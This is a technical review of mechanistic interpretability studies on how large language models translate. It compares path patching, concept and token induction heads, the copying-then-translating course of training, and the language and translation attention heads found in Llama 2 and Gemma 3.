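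### Patching only the part that concerns translation

Changing a prompt from "into Chinese" to "into Nothing" removes the request for a translation, but it also makes the sentence odd and introduces a word with its own sound, length and associations. Any of these differences can change a head's output, and patching the whole output carries all of them over.

In the version they published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced subspace-intervened path patching, which replaces only part of a component's output. They start with many pairs of prompts and calculate how the component's output differs within each pair. They then separate the directions that reflect translation in general (the subspace) from those specific to the dataset. With the columns of a matrix $W$ as perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, Papernotes gives the patched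 output as

$$\tilde{a} = WW^{\top} a(X_-) + (I - WW^{\top})\, a(X_+)$$

Here $a(X_+)$ is the component's output on the intact prompt and $a(X_-)$ is its output on the corrupted one. The first term is the translation part of $a(X_-)$, and the second is everything in $a(X_+)$ except the translation part.

Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, and the first is the translation part. Its output is (5, 3) on the intact prompt and (1, 7) on the corrupted one. An ordinary patch inserts (1, 7), while a subspace patch inserts (1, 3), so any effect of the subspace patch on the answer comes from the change in the first number.

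The difficulty is that neither prompt produced the output (1, 3). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a patch can change a model's answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Another hypothetical pair of numbers illustrates their argument. The first number varies between prompts but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The second is zero for every normal prompt, although later layers would react if it weren't. The head outputs (1, 0) on the intact prompt and (−1, 0) on the corrupted one. Patching the whole output changes nothing, because only the first number differs and no later component uses it.

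Now suppose a researcher patches only along the diagonal direction, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The component along the diagonal, (−0.5, −0.5), comes from the corrupted prompt, and the perpendicular component, (0.5, −0.5), comes from the intact prompt. They add up to (0, −1). Because the second number is no longer zero, the later layers respond to it and the answer changes. The researcher may conclude that the head stores the relevant information along the diagonal, although the head plays no part in producing the answer.

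Makelov and colleagues also found this effect in practice in two tasks, recalling facts and working out which person in a sentence receives something. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They also argue that the practical examples depend heavily on how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Geiger is also an author of the published version of the paper he criticized.

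Zhang and colleagues' method is probably less exposed to this problem than one that searches for the direction that changes the answer most. Such a search could lead to the diagonal because the diagonal has an effect. Zhang and colleagues instead derive their directions from differences between intact and corrupted prompts. In the example, the two outputs differ only in the first number, so their method would patch that number and correctly show no effect. With real data, the selected directions will be imperfect and could still include a small component along an unused direction.

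It is also easy to check the effect by patching the component's whole output. If the subspace patch has a large effect and the full patch has none, the effect is suspect. Zhang and colleagues had earlier patched whole outputs and also found that fewer than 5% of components matter. The broad result therefore doesn't depend on the subspace method, although agreement on the number of components doesn't show that each head passes the check.

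### How the corrupted prompt selects the heads

Path patching can detect a component only if its output differs between the two prompts. *How to Think About Activation Patching* presents this as a strength, because it lets researchers ignore what the prompts share and isolate the part they care about. But in word-level translation, the prompts share half of the task, so path patching can miss components that perform that half.

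Each corruption can miss a head that the model needs. In the flower prompt, for example, one hypothetical head might carry the name of the target language to the last position, while another always carries the source word there. The model would need both to produce 花. Replacing 中文 with "Nothing" would change the language head's output but not the word head's, so only the language head would appear important. Replacing "flower" with "snow" would make only the word head appear important.

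Of the ten example prompt pairs that Zhang and colleagues give, six remove the name of the target language and four keep it but change the verb or noun that asks for a translation. None changes the source word. The selection therefore favors heads that respond to the language name, and averaging can strengthen this bias. Suppose one head changes the logit by 2% only when the language name is missing, another does so only when the verb or noun is different, and all ten pairs appear equally often. Their average effects are 1.2% and 0.8%, so a threshold of 1% would count only the first head as important, although both effects are equally strong when they occur.

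Zhang and colleagues found source heads even though "flower" is the same in both prompts, probably because these heads attend to the source word only when the prompt asks for a translation. By the time the vector at the last position reaches such a head, it may already contain the information that a Chinese word has to follow, which could direct the head's attention to "flower". The "Nothing" prompt lacks that information, so the head attends elsewhere and its output changes. Comparing the two prompts would not reveal a head that passes on the source word regardless of the task.

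The direction of the patch also matters, as the notes *Causal Interventions* point out. Zhang and colleagues put corrupted outputs into an intact run and look for damage, whereas Todd and colleagues put good outputs into a corrupted run and look for repair. If two heads both supply the information "Chinese", Zhang and colleagues' test could miss both, because losing one may do little harm while the other still supplies it. A repair test could find both, because either one might be enough to repair a prompt that lacks the information.

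The 5% of heads that Zhang and colleagues report are those whose direct contribution at the last position changes when the request for a translation is removed, so they are not a complete list of what Llama 2 uses to translate a word. Finding the heads that carry the word's meaning would require prompts that keep the request and change the word. Lasnier and colleagues do this with whole sentences, corrupting the target language and the meaning separately, and find different heads for each.

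## Copying, association and shared meaning as routes to a translated word

A model can translate a word correctly by different routes, and the answer alone doesn't show which one it used. The Spanish "incorrectamente" (incorrectly) is "incorretamente" in Portuguese, and an older Portuguese spelling is identical to the Spanish, so a model can get this word right by copying it, without knowing what it means. The English "biology" looks nothing like the Chinese 生物学, but the two probably often appear together, for example in glossaries and lists of university courses, so a model could learn to associate them. "Bronchitis" and 支气管炎 don't share any tokens either, and they probably appear together less often, so the model may have to work out what "bronchitis" means and then find a Chinese word for it.

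If a test mixes words that a model can copy with words that it can't, researchers can draw the wrong conclusion about the model's components. An attention head that copies tokens might seem essential for translating from Spanish to Portuguese, which spell many words the same way, but it couldn't turn "biology" into 生物学.

### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy meanings

The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described can repeat a text token by token. Translation requires more than this, because even the number of tokens may change. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish these token induction heads from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

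To find concept induction heads, the researchers needed a case where copying a word differs from copying its next token. Suppose a tokenizer splits "waxwing", the name of a bird, into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, so "waxwing" should come next. The researchers take one head's output at the last of the repeated tokens and patch it into a corrupted prompt that doesn't contain the word. If this makes "ax" more probable after "w", the head was carrying more than the next token. To find token induction heads, they replace the word with random tokens and measure only the next token.

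They scored every head in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Few heads ranked high on both measures. When a model was about to repeat "windowpane", its token heads attended to the next token, "window", and its concept heads to the end of the word, "ane". Each concept head had a small effect. The strongest in Llama 2 7B raised the probability of the later token by only 0.0011 on average, about ten times the effect of the second strongest. Ablating a single head would therefore show little, so they ablated many at once.

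Their translation test was a vocabulary list with ten foreign words, followed by the English translations of the first nine. The model had to supply the tenth. They left out pairs that begin with the same token, so a model couldn't score by copying the start of the foreign word. In Llama 2 7B, the two kinds of head had very different effects:

| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
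|---|---|---|
| translate a word into English | accuracy falls | little change |
| give a synonym or antonym | accuracy falls | little change |
| copy an English word | little change | little change |
| copy nonsense tokens | little change | accuracy falls sharply |

A model can copy an English word either by its tokens or by its meaning, so it could still copy the word after losing one kind of head. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and moving other phrases around.

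This is good evidence that translation depends on the concept heads, because Feucht and colleagues selected them using a copying task that involved no translation. In Pythia 6.9B, however, ablating token heads also harmed translation. The researchers have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of copying may not have fully separated in this model, which had far less training than the others.

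The difference was also smaller for single-token French words, where ablating concept heads harmed translation less. Token heads may be able to help when the whole word is one token. This matters for other experiments because many word lists favour single-token words, for which the two routes are hardest to tell apart.

Feucht and colleagues also took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish into Italian and patched them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for another word. The model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child". They then patched the heads that Todd and colleagues had linked to recognising the task from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one. This changed the answer's language to English but kept its meaning. So one set of heads can carry the word's meaning and another the output language, as the whole-vector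 patches of Dumas and colleagues had suggested. But the language patch failed to produce Italian in the Japanese-to-Chinese prompt.

Concept heads bring a word's meaning to the position where the model has to answer. Later layers then have to turn that meaning into a Chinese word. These experiments don't show whether those layers use a general procedure or an association learned separately for each pair of words.

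### Words that appear together in training

He, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Pivots Enable Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of association in OLMo, a model whose training text is public. They used 2,000 words in English, French, Chinese and Japanese, with five solved examples in each prompt.

Their score corrects for answers that are easy to guess. Suppose the model gives a French word an average probability of 0.45 per token when asked to translate the right English word. The researchers also ask the model to translate nine other English words and measure the probability of the same French answer. If this probability averages 0.10, perhaps because the end of the French word is easy to predict from its beginning, the score is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35.

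They then applied the logit lens to OLMo 7B and found the token that reached the highest probability in any layer. If this token was part of the prompt or the answer, they classified the translation as co-occurrence behaviour, meaning that the model had gone directly from one word to the other. Otherwise they called it semantic pivot behaviour. "Biology" led directly to its Chinese translation. For "bronchitis", the most probable token was "lung", which they interpreted as an intermediate step.

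If association explains the direct translations, those word pairs should appear together in the training text more often than pivot pairs do. He and colleagues counted the documents containing both words of each pair and calculated an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen direct pair has a higher count than a randomly chosen pivot pair. A value of 0.5 means the count doesn't help tell them apart. The AUC was between 0.60 and 0.65 when one of the languages was English, and between 0.49 and 0.58 otherwise. Co-occurrence is therefore a weak predictor for pairs with English and nearly useless for most of the others.

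The classification is also rough. The English "flower" that Wendler and colleagues saw in the middle layers would count as a semantic pivot in translation from French to Chinese, since it is in neither the question nor the answer, but as direct in translation from English. The model's confidence may also affect the classification, because another token can more easily have the highest probability across the layers when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Rare words are likely to have both low-confidence answers and low co-occurrence counts, which could produce the observed correlation even if the model used the same procedure for every word.

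He and colleagues also looked for pivots in the training text. For each translation, they collected tokens that were unusually common both in documents with the source word and in documents with the target word, and had a language model remove meaningless ones. The combined probability of these tokens in English-to-Chinese translation peaked at layer 28 and then fell. It stayed below 0.2, but 50 average tokens would together have a probability of only about 0.001. This shows that words on the same topic become more likely before the answer does. But like the English words that the lens shows in Llama 2, they could be a by-product that isn't necessary for the translation.

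After another 1,000 training steps on documents rich in likely pivots, OLMo 1B had an average score of 0.155, compared with 0.142 after the same amount of training on the original data. But ordinary multilingual documents raised the score to 0.151, so selecting documents for pivots accounted for only about a third of the gain. Even this third is uncertain because the selected text also contained more Chinese and less French and Japanese.

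In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner and colleagues tested association in another way. They counted how often each source word, its translation, and the two within 150 characters of each other had appeared by the time their model first translated the pair correctly. Together, the three counts explained only 8.7% of the variation in when the model learned a pair. Co-occurrence accounted for 37.3% of that, or about 3% of the total. If the model had mostly memorised individual pairs, these counts should have explained much more of the variation.

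Text that mixes languages can still be important for translation. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing bilingual documents from the training data lowered BLEU scores by 56%, while adding translated text back largely restored them. The removal hardly affected understanding and reasoning. One way to reconcile the two results is that bilingual text teaches a model how two languages correspond in general, which helps it translate words that never appeared together in its training data.

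### Copying comes first

The concept-patching tests on EuroLLM couldn't show how translation begins, because the model's first checkpoint came too late in training. Körner and colleagues therefore trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text in nine languages, half of it English, and saved 200 checkpoints over 37 billion tokens. They didn't deliberately include translated text, although a small share of the sentences happened to have a match in another language.

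| Tokens of training | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | copied an answer from the solved examples in 33.6% of its outputs, the highest rate |
| 7.5 billion | began to copy the source word more often than the examples |
| 9.5 billion | repeated words with 94.1% accuracy when asked to |
| about 11 billion | first translated words that share no tokens with their translation |
| 37 billion | translated 32.1% of the words correctly |

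Copying was the most common mistake. Between 7 and 15 billion tokens, the model wrongly copied an example or the source word in up to 56.3% of its outputs in the translation task. Sometimes it copied only the beginning of a word. When asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French, it kept "irr" and wrote "irréparable" (irreparable) instead of "erroné".

But the model also got its first correct translations by copying. It first learned words that are identical in both languages, then words that share some tokens, and was slowest to learn words that share none. Early on, a rise in accuracy could therefore just mean that the model had become better at copying.

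Learning was also unstable. The model translated 57.8% of the word pairs correctly at at least one checkpoint, but only 32.1% at the last one. A correct translation at a single checkpoint may therefore not mean that the model has learned the word for good.

### How the translation overtakes the copy

Körner and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the competition between the translation and the source word. At each layer $L$, they calculated a translation-over-copy margin:

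$$m_L = \log p_L(w_{\text{tgt}}) - \log p_L(w_{\text{src}})$$

Here $w_{\text{tgt}}$ is the correct translation, $w_{\text{src}}$ is the source word, and each log-probability is an average over the word's tokens. The margin is positive when the translation has the higher log-probability under the lens and negative when the copy does. The change from one layer to the next, $m_{L+1} - m_L$, shows which of the two rose relative to the other.

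Suppose the model has to translate "cloud" into the French "nuage", and the lens gives these invented values:

| Layer | "nuage" | "cloud" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −0.5 |
| 13 | −6.6 | −5.1 | −1.5 |
| 22 | −1.5 | −1.8 | 0.3 |
| 23 | −0.4 | −2.4 | 2.0 |

The margin falls by 1.0 from layer 12 to layer 13, so this step promotes copying, although "nuage" also becomes more probable. By layer 23, the translation's average probability per token is $e^{2.0} \approx 7.4$ times the copy's.

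In the trained model, the steps from layer 7 to 8 and from 12 to 13 clearly promoted copying, and those between layers 15 and 17 did so more weakly. The model developed these steps early and kept them. As training continued, the translation gained a little on the copied word in most other layers, especially near the output, until it more often finished ahead. So the model learned to translate without unlearning copying. The margin between the translation and the copied word is subject to the usual limits of the logit lens.

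### Turning copying up and down

Körner and colleagues used ExPLAIND to find out which parameters cause the copying. This method estimates how much each group of parameters contributed to changes in the model's predictions during training. It pointed to the value matrices in layers 0 to 2, which determine what information attention heads take from the tokens they attend to. Such estimates don't prove causation, so the researchers then changed the parameters directly.

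Doubling these values in the final model almost tripled its copying. Halving them cut the number of exact copies of the source word from 2,203 to 964, while translation accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points. Most of this loss came from words where copying gives the right answer. The parameters in layers 0 to 2 seem to influence whether the model copies the source word, and most translation still works when much of their effect is removed.

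ExPLAIND also identified parameters in layers 6 to 9 that seemed to suppress copying, but both doubling and halving these parameters made the model copy more words from the solved examples. The researchers therefore suggest that these layers mainly help determine where the model copies from. However, any disturbance might also make a model copy from the examples. Scaling a similar number of parameters in other layers would help rule this out.

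The role of layers 6 to 9 also changed during training. In the first half, both doubling and halving their parameters reduced copying of the source word. After about 20 billion tokens, doubling them increased copying and halving them had little effect. A component identified as "copying" or "anti-copying" at one checkpoint may therefore play a different role later.

### Combining layers from different checkpoints

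Körner and colleagues tested whether a model's middle layers are ready before the rest, which the accuracy of the whole model can't show. They built hybrids by combining layers 0 to 9 and 16 to 23 of the final model with layers 10 to 15 from an earlier checkpoint, without further training. If a hybrid translates well, the middle layers from the checkpoint must already do most of what the final model needs from them.

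When the final model's middle layers were replaced with those from 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the hybrid reached 90% of the final model's accuracy. With middle layers from 25 billion tokens, it reached 98%. The complete model did worse at these checkpoints, so much of its later improvement must have come from the layers before and after the middle ones. Putting the final model's middle layers into an earlier checkpoint didn't improve translation on its own, which also suggests that the other layers had to adapt to them.

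The early peak in copying disappeared in hybrids that combined the final versions of layers 0 to 15 with the last layers from earlier checkpoints. When layers 10 to 15 came from the earlier checkpoints instead, the peak was higher than in the original model. The lower and middle layers therefore seem to work together to suppress mistaken copying.

Körner and colleagues conclude that layers 10 to 15 contain a general mechanism based on shared meanings. This fits the concept-patching results for EuroLLM, but swapping layers doesn't show what their vectors represent. These layers could instead contain many separate associations between words. The weak effect of co-occurrence counts makes that less likely, and the logit lens shows words in all nine languages staying close together until about layer 15. Both results are less direct evidence than a patch that transfers a meaning from one language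 to another.

### Does a model have to learn copying first?

A model might need to copy words before it can translate them, or it might learn copying first only because copying is easier. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested these possibilities by reducing the incentive to copy. Two models with 1 billion parameters were trained on the same text, but for one of them, training ignored every token that the model could have predicted by repeating an earlier sequence. These tokens made up 31.7% of the total.

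That model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Yet it translated words from eight languages into English slightly better, averaging 6.1% accuracy compared with 4.3%. A stricter version, which also ignored near-repetitions, was 89% worse at repeating random tokens and reached 7.9% in translation.

These accuracies are very low, and only four of the eight languages improved clearly, or five with the stricter version. The experiment therefore can't show that less copying produces good translators, but it does suggest that a model can start learning to translate without first becoming good at copying. The models still developed some concept heads, which fits the division that Feucht and colleagues found between copying tokens and copying meanings.

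### Controlling for copying in a test

Suppose a list has 100 word pairs, 40 of which are spelled the same in both languages. A model that always copies would score 40%, while one that translates half the words and never copies by mistake would score 50%. The scores are close, although the first model can't translate at all. Researchers can tell these models apart by reporting separate scores for identical words, words with some shared tokens and words with none. Pairs with no shared tokens are the best test of translation, but leaving out the others would hide how much copying helps in ordinary use.

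Choosing languages with different scripts removes most of the overlap, but some scripts share characters. Chinese and Japanese share many, and this pair and Spanish and Portuguese had the most identical words in the list that Körner and colleagues used. Mistaken copying was also especially common for these languages at the end of training. It may persist in these pairs because copying so often gives the right translation.

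Some copied words look right but mean something else in the target language. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner and colleagues found that EuroLLM copied the French "coin" (corner) and "course" (racing) into English unchanged. It also copied "balustrade" where the list gave "rail", although "balustrade" is an English word too and arguably correct. Automatic scoring counts all three as errors, so researchers need to check copied answers by hand before they conclude that a model can't translate a word.

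Scoring only the first token makes it easier to mistake copying for translation. "Organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token, so a model that copies just the start of a word can get credit for an answer it never completes. Feucht and colleagues reduce this risk by excluding pairs with the same first token. Wendler and colleagues' filter compares answers only with English, so for a pair like French and German, researchers would also have to compare the answer with the source word.

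Körner and colleagues acknowledge that leaving identical words out of the solved examples may discourage correct copying. Including many could have the opposite effect. A researcher can measure this by asking the same questions twice, once with an identical pair among the examples and once without.

Examples also give the model other words to copy. In tasks with only a few possible answers, one of the examples may already contain the right one. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples with the same answer as the question, the ordinary model's average over 34 tasks fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. Its word-translation score stayed at 4.3%, since different words seldom have the same translation. But copying from the examples can still cause translation errors, as it did early in Körner and colleagues' training run. It therefore helps to count copies of the examples separately from copies of the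 source word.

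## Do the components found with single words also drive sentence translation?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the heads that path patching had identified with one-word prompts in Llama 2 7B also matter for translating sentences. They trained only those heads on human translations of whole sentences and kept all other parameters fixed. For comparison, they separately trained the whole model and a random selection of components with the same number of parameters as those heads.

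The training sentences came from Flores-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages, and from the 2017 to 2022 editions of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. The test sentences came from WMT 2023 and 2024. The table gives the preprint's BLEU scores, which Zhang and colleagues may have revised for the published version.

| Direction | Before training | Whole model | Word-level heads | Random components |
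|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 15.6 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 16.9 |
| German to English | 24.8 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 32.5 |
| Russian to English | 20.2 | 25.8 | 27.8 | 23.7 |
| English to Chinese | 17.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 26.4 |
| English to German | 13.0 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 22.7 |
| English to Russian | 12.8 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 15.8 |

Training the word-level heads worked about as well as training the whole model, and better than training random components in all six directions. However, the preprint reports two different scores for the word-level heads on English to Chinese, 30.7 in one table and 27.6 in another. The lower score would put them well behind the whole model and only 1.2 points ahead of the random components.

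### Why random components also help

The random components also improved a lot. Their gain was 23% of the word-level heads' gain for Chinese to English, 63% for German to English and 66% for English to German. On COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, even the Chinese-to-English share was 63%.

Part of the reason may be that the untrained model often doesn't answer in the right language. In *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that without solved examples, the same model gave 45% of its English-to-German answers and 33% of its English-to-Chinese answers in the wrong language. Its BLEU score for English to German was 12.6 overall but 21.9 for answers that were in German and didn't get stuck repeating themselves. Zhang and colleagues' random components reached 22.7, so much of their gain could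 come from learning to answer in German. This is an inference from two studies with different prompts and test sentences, and the error-free answers may have been to easier sentences.

Correcting the output language can't explain the gains into English, where Wang and colleagues saw the wrong language in only 2% to 5% of answers. But their prompt gave the model a German-to-English score of 35.3 without further training, about what Zhang and colleagues got by training the whole model. Zhang and colleagues' training may therefore have partly made up for a poor prompt.

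Training fewer of the word-level heads gives stronger evidence that they matter for sentence translation. Training only the eight highest-ranked heads raised the Chinese-to-English score to 18.7, well above the 16.9 from training random components with about 16 times as many parameters. With 32 heads, the score reached 20.4, the same as from training the whole model, and it hardly improved beyond 64 heads. The single-word ranking evidently helps identify which heads are worth training for sentences.

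It is unclear how many heads were trained. The preprint's headline figure is 64 heads, which have 0.134 billion parameters by its count, but the main comparison trained 0.27 billion, which corresponds to 128 heads. That is an eighth of the model's heads and far more than the 51 or fewer that passed the 1% threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Czech and Japanese, using heads they had chosen with English-to-Chinese words. The English-to-Czech score rose from 4.4 to 20.8, compared with 20.2 for the whole model and 15.8 for random components. The Japanese-to-English score rose from 10.8 to 18.7, compared with 17.4 and 14.0. So the choice of heads carries over to other languages. Because the training sentences came from collections that include Czech and Japanese, the result doesn't show that training a model only on Chinese improves its Czech.

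Training only some heads also preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Training the whole model on translation out of English lowered accuracy from 45.9% to 40.2%, while training the word-level heads left it at 46.2%. But training random components did about as well, at 46.1%, so the benefit came from training fewer parameters, not from choosing the right ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Mistral 7B, its accuracy fell from 62.7% to as low as 40.3%. A drop that large suggests the training settings were too aggressive for a whole model, which would make full training an easy baseline to match.

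### What training can't show

A head that is useful to train may not be one the model already used to translate sentences, because training changes what the head attends to and what it passes on. Path patching selects heads whose output directly affects the answer, and it may be easy to train a new ability into such heads whatever they did before. Some of the random components were probably in early layers, where they had less direct influence.

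One result suggests that training on sentences builds on the existing heads. After Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on translated sentences, path patching with single words picked out almost the same heads as before. Training on another billion tokens of ordinary text changed them much more. But both this comparison and the ablation experiment in the preprint used single words. To find out what a model uses to translate sentences, researchers have to intervene while it translates them.

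### Corrupting a sentence prompt in two ways

Lasnier and colleagues used sentences from the start to search for important heads. They studied translation in both directions between English and ten other languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof. Their main results are for Gemma 3 12B, and they ran smaller versions of the experiments on other Gemma 3 models and on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models.

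Their prompts contain five solved examples and then a new sentence, with no instruction and no language names. The model has to work out from the examples that it should translate, and into which language. Each corrupted prompt removes one of these two pieces of information, as in this made-up example for English to French:

| Prompt | Example sentence | Answer shown with it | What the model can't infer |
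|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | The shop is closed. | Le magasin est fermé. | nothing is missing |
| Language corrupted | The shop is closed. | La tienda está cerrada. | that the answer should be in French |
| Meaning corrupted | The shop is closed. | Il pleut depuis ce matin. | that the answer should mean the same |

In the language-corrupted prompt, the answers are correct translations into a mixture of other languages. In the meaning-corrupted prompt, they are unrelated French sentences. The new sentence stays the same in all three prompts.

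Lasnier and colleagues then choose the answer token with the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions from the intact and corrupted prompts. Take the French translation of "I saw the green car". Suppose the first French token has a probability of 0.90 with the intact prompt and 0.30 with the language-corrupted one, and a single other token gets the rest. The divergence at this position is

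$$0.90 \ln\frac{0.90}{0.30} + 0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.70} \approx 0.79$$

At "voiture", where the answer is already clearly in French, the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.90. The divergence there is only about 0.02, so the researchers would run their test at the first token.

At the chosen position, they run the corrupted prompt but replace one head's output with its average output over many intact prompts. The head's score is the change in the log-probability of the correct token $y$:

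$$\Delta_h = \log P(y \mid \text{corrupted, head } h \text{ patched}) - \log P(y \mid \text{corrupted})$$

If patching a head raises the probability of the correct token from 0.30 to 0.60, its score is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This test measures repair, as Todd and colleagues' did, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked for damage.

### Language heads and translation heads

Only 5 to 10 heads stood out in each test, and they were largely the same for all 20 directions. Lasnier and colleagues call the heads that repair the language-corrupted prompt "language heads" and the heads that repair the meaning-corrupted prompt "translation heads".

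To see how far the two groups overlap, they compared the top 5% of heads in each. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In Gemma 3 12B, the index was 0.13. For two groups of equal size, this means about 23% of the heads in one are also in the other. Two random groups would share about 5%, for an index of roughly 0.03. So the groups are mostly separate, but they share more heads than expected by chance. The index was typically below 0.2 in the other models too.

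The pattern was less clear in the smallest models. Gemma 3 270M had many moderately important heads, including some that made the correct token less likely. In Qwen models, which struggle to write Swahili, hardly any heads stood out for English to Swahili. *Focusing on Language* also reports language-specific heads in Aya-23 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B using a different scoring method, so the evidence for such heads doesn't come only from this kind of patching.

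Lasnier and colleagues next tested whether these heads could make a model translate without being told to. They gave the model a sentence in the same layout but without solved examples, so the prompt did not specify the task. They then added the heads' average outputs to the residual stream as steering vectors at every token the model generated. Steering about 1% of all heads from each group made Gemma 3 12B translate about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. The average BLEU score with steering was 34.9, compared with 37.5 for an ordinary prompt with five solved examples.

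The model needed both kinds of vector to translate reliably. Steering only the translation heads made it translate some English sentences well, but into Chinese or Spanish instead of French. Steering only the language heads sometimes made it answer just "Vrai" (true). The separation isn't perfect, because in three of the five examples that Lasnier and colleagues print, steering the language heads alone produced a full French translation. Perhaps translating is often the most natural way for the model to respond to an English sentence once it is pushed towards French.

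### The same meaning vector for different languages

If translation heads encode only the instruction to preserve meaning, their vectors should work for any language pair. Lasnier and colleagues tested this by combining the language vector from one translation direction with the meaning vector from another. The scores stayed about the same whichever direction the meaning vector came from, except when Wolof was involved. The model is poor at Wolof, and its Wolof vectors are probably poor too.

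The vectors fit this result. For the most important translation head, the average vectors for different translation directions had cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9. For the most important language head, they were similar mainly when the target language was the same, with a few exceptions, such as Spanish and Portuguese. In Gemma 3 4B, decoding the language vector for French gave tokens such as "French" and "Québec", and decoding the one for Swahili gave "Tanzania" and "Kenya". Decoding the meaning vectors gave a jumble of tokens in many scripts.

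All 20 directions have English on one side, so this doesn't show that the same vector would work from Hindi to Japanese. The vector also can't contain the meaning of any one sentence, such as one about a green car, because it is averaged over many sentences. It can lead the model to preserve the meaning of the current sentence, but other components have to supply that meaning. By contrast, the word vectors that Dumas and colleagues averaged all stood for the same concept.

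### Switching the heads off

Steering shows that the heads can cause translation when the prompt is unclear. To test whether ordinary translation depends on them, Lasnier and colleagues explicitly instructed Gemma 3 12B to translate and set the heads' outputs to zero. Zeroing as few as 1% of the heads clearly harmed translation, much more than zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

The damage depended on the direction:

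| Heads removed | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | quality collapses and the model mixes languages | quality declines gradually, in English |
| Translation heads | quality declines more gradually | quality falls sharply, in English |

Without its language heads, the model began one French sentence correctly, then switched to Spanish and finished in English: "dióxido de carbono per unit of GDP". Without its translation heads, it stayed in French in the printed examples but left out content. A passage about how the scientific method guides research became a single sentence about science as an attempt to understand the world. In other cases, the model repeated the source sentence.

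Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to English because English makes up so much of the training text. Language heads would then have to override this default when the target is French or Chinese, and would be needed less when it is English. The head scores are consistent with this, since language heads had smaller effects on translation into English.

Many word-level experiments translate into Chinese, so this asymmetry may make language heads look more prominent than they would in a test into English.

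### How the word-level heads compare

Lasnier and colleagues also ran their test on Llama 2 7B, translating from English to Chinese, to look up the heads that Zhang and colleagues had ranked highest using single words. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 31 is the last.

| Head | Rank with single words | Role with sentences |
|---|---|---|
| layer 31, head 8 | 1 | almost no effect |
| layer 30, head 18 | among the top 5 | language head |
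| layer 14, head 10 | among the top 5 | language head |
| layer 12, head 17 | among the top 5 | language head |
| layer 16, head 26 | among the top 5 | language head |
| layer 15, head 9 | 8 | third-ranked translation head |

Both groups found five of these six heads, although they used different prompts, scores and patching methods. If the language heads are the top 5% of all heads, five heads chosen at random would usually include none of them. This overlap is the best direct evidence that components found with single words also matter for sentences. However, it comes from one model and one language pair, and most of the agreement is on language heads.

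The most likely reason for this is the choice of corrupted prompts, although neither study tests it. Zhang and colleagues mostly removed the name of the target language, which favours heads that respond to it. Wang and colleagues kept the target language and mismatched the answers in ten solved examples, much like Lasnier and colleagues' meaning-corrupted prompt. None of the six heads in the table is among the 12 that Wang and colleagues list for Llama 2 7B, but three of the first five on that list are among Lasnier and colleagues' top five translation heads for English to Chinese. The heads a study finds seem to depend more on what information its corrupted prompts remove than on whether it uses words or sentences.

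The match with Wang and colleagues is slightly uncertain. Wang and colleagues write in their appendix that the first number in each pair is the head and the second is the layer, but Lasnier and colleagues read the pairs the other way round. Lasnier and colleagues are probably right, because the first numbers are all between 9 and 16 and Wang and colleagues place the heads in the middle layers.

### The top head that disappeared

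The most important head for single words had almost no effect on sentences, which is harder to explain. It may matter only for single words, for example because it responds to the opening quotation mark or to the name of a language, neither of which Lasnier and colleagues' prompts rely on. Differences in method could also produce this result.

One difference is that Zhang and colleagues measured the change in the correct token's logit, while Lasnier and colleagues used its log-probability. A head in the last layer that raised the logits of 花 and all its competitors equally would therefore look important in the first study but not in the second.

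Averaging could matter too. If this head supplies something specific to each word, such as the direction of 花 for "flower" and of 雪 for "snow", its average over many prompts won't help with any particular answer. The effect would then vanish in Lasnier and colleagues' test even if the head did the same job in sentences. Running both tests on the same words and sentences, with log-probability as the score, would help separate these explanations.

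### Vectors that fix the language but not always the translation

Wang and colleagues tried to use the attention heads they had identified to correct translation mistakes. They summed the average outputs of the 32 most important heads and put this vector into Llama 2 7B at layer 11 while it translated without solved examples. Answers in the wrong language fell by 70% to 92%, depending on the translation direction. But the BLEU score fell by more than a third for Chinese to English and German to English, hardly changed for English to German, and rose by 18% for English to Chinese. In a separate test with one solved example in the prompt, the vector made the model repeat itself much more often.

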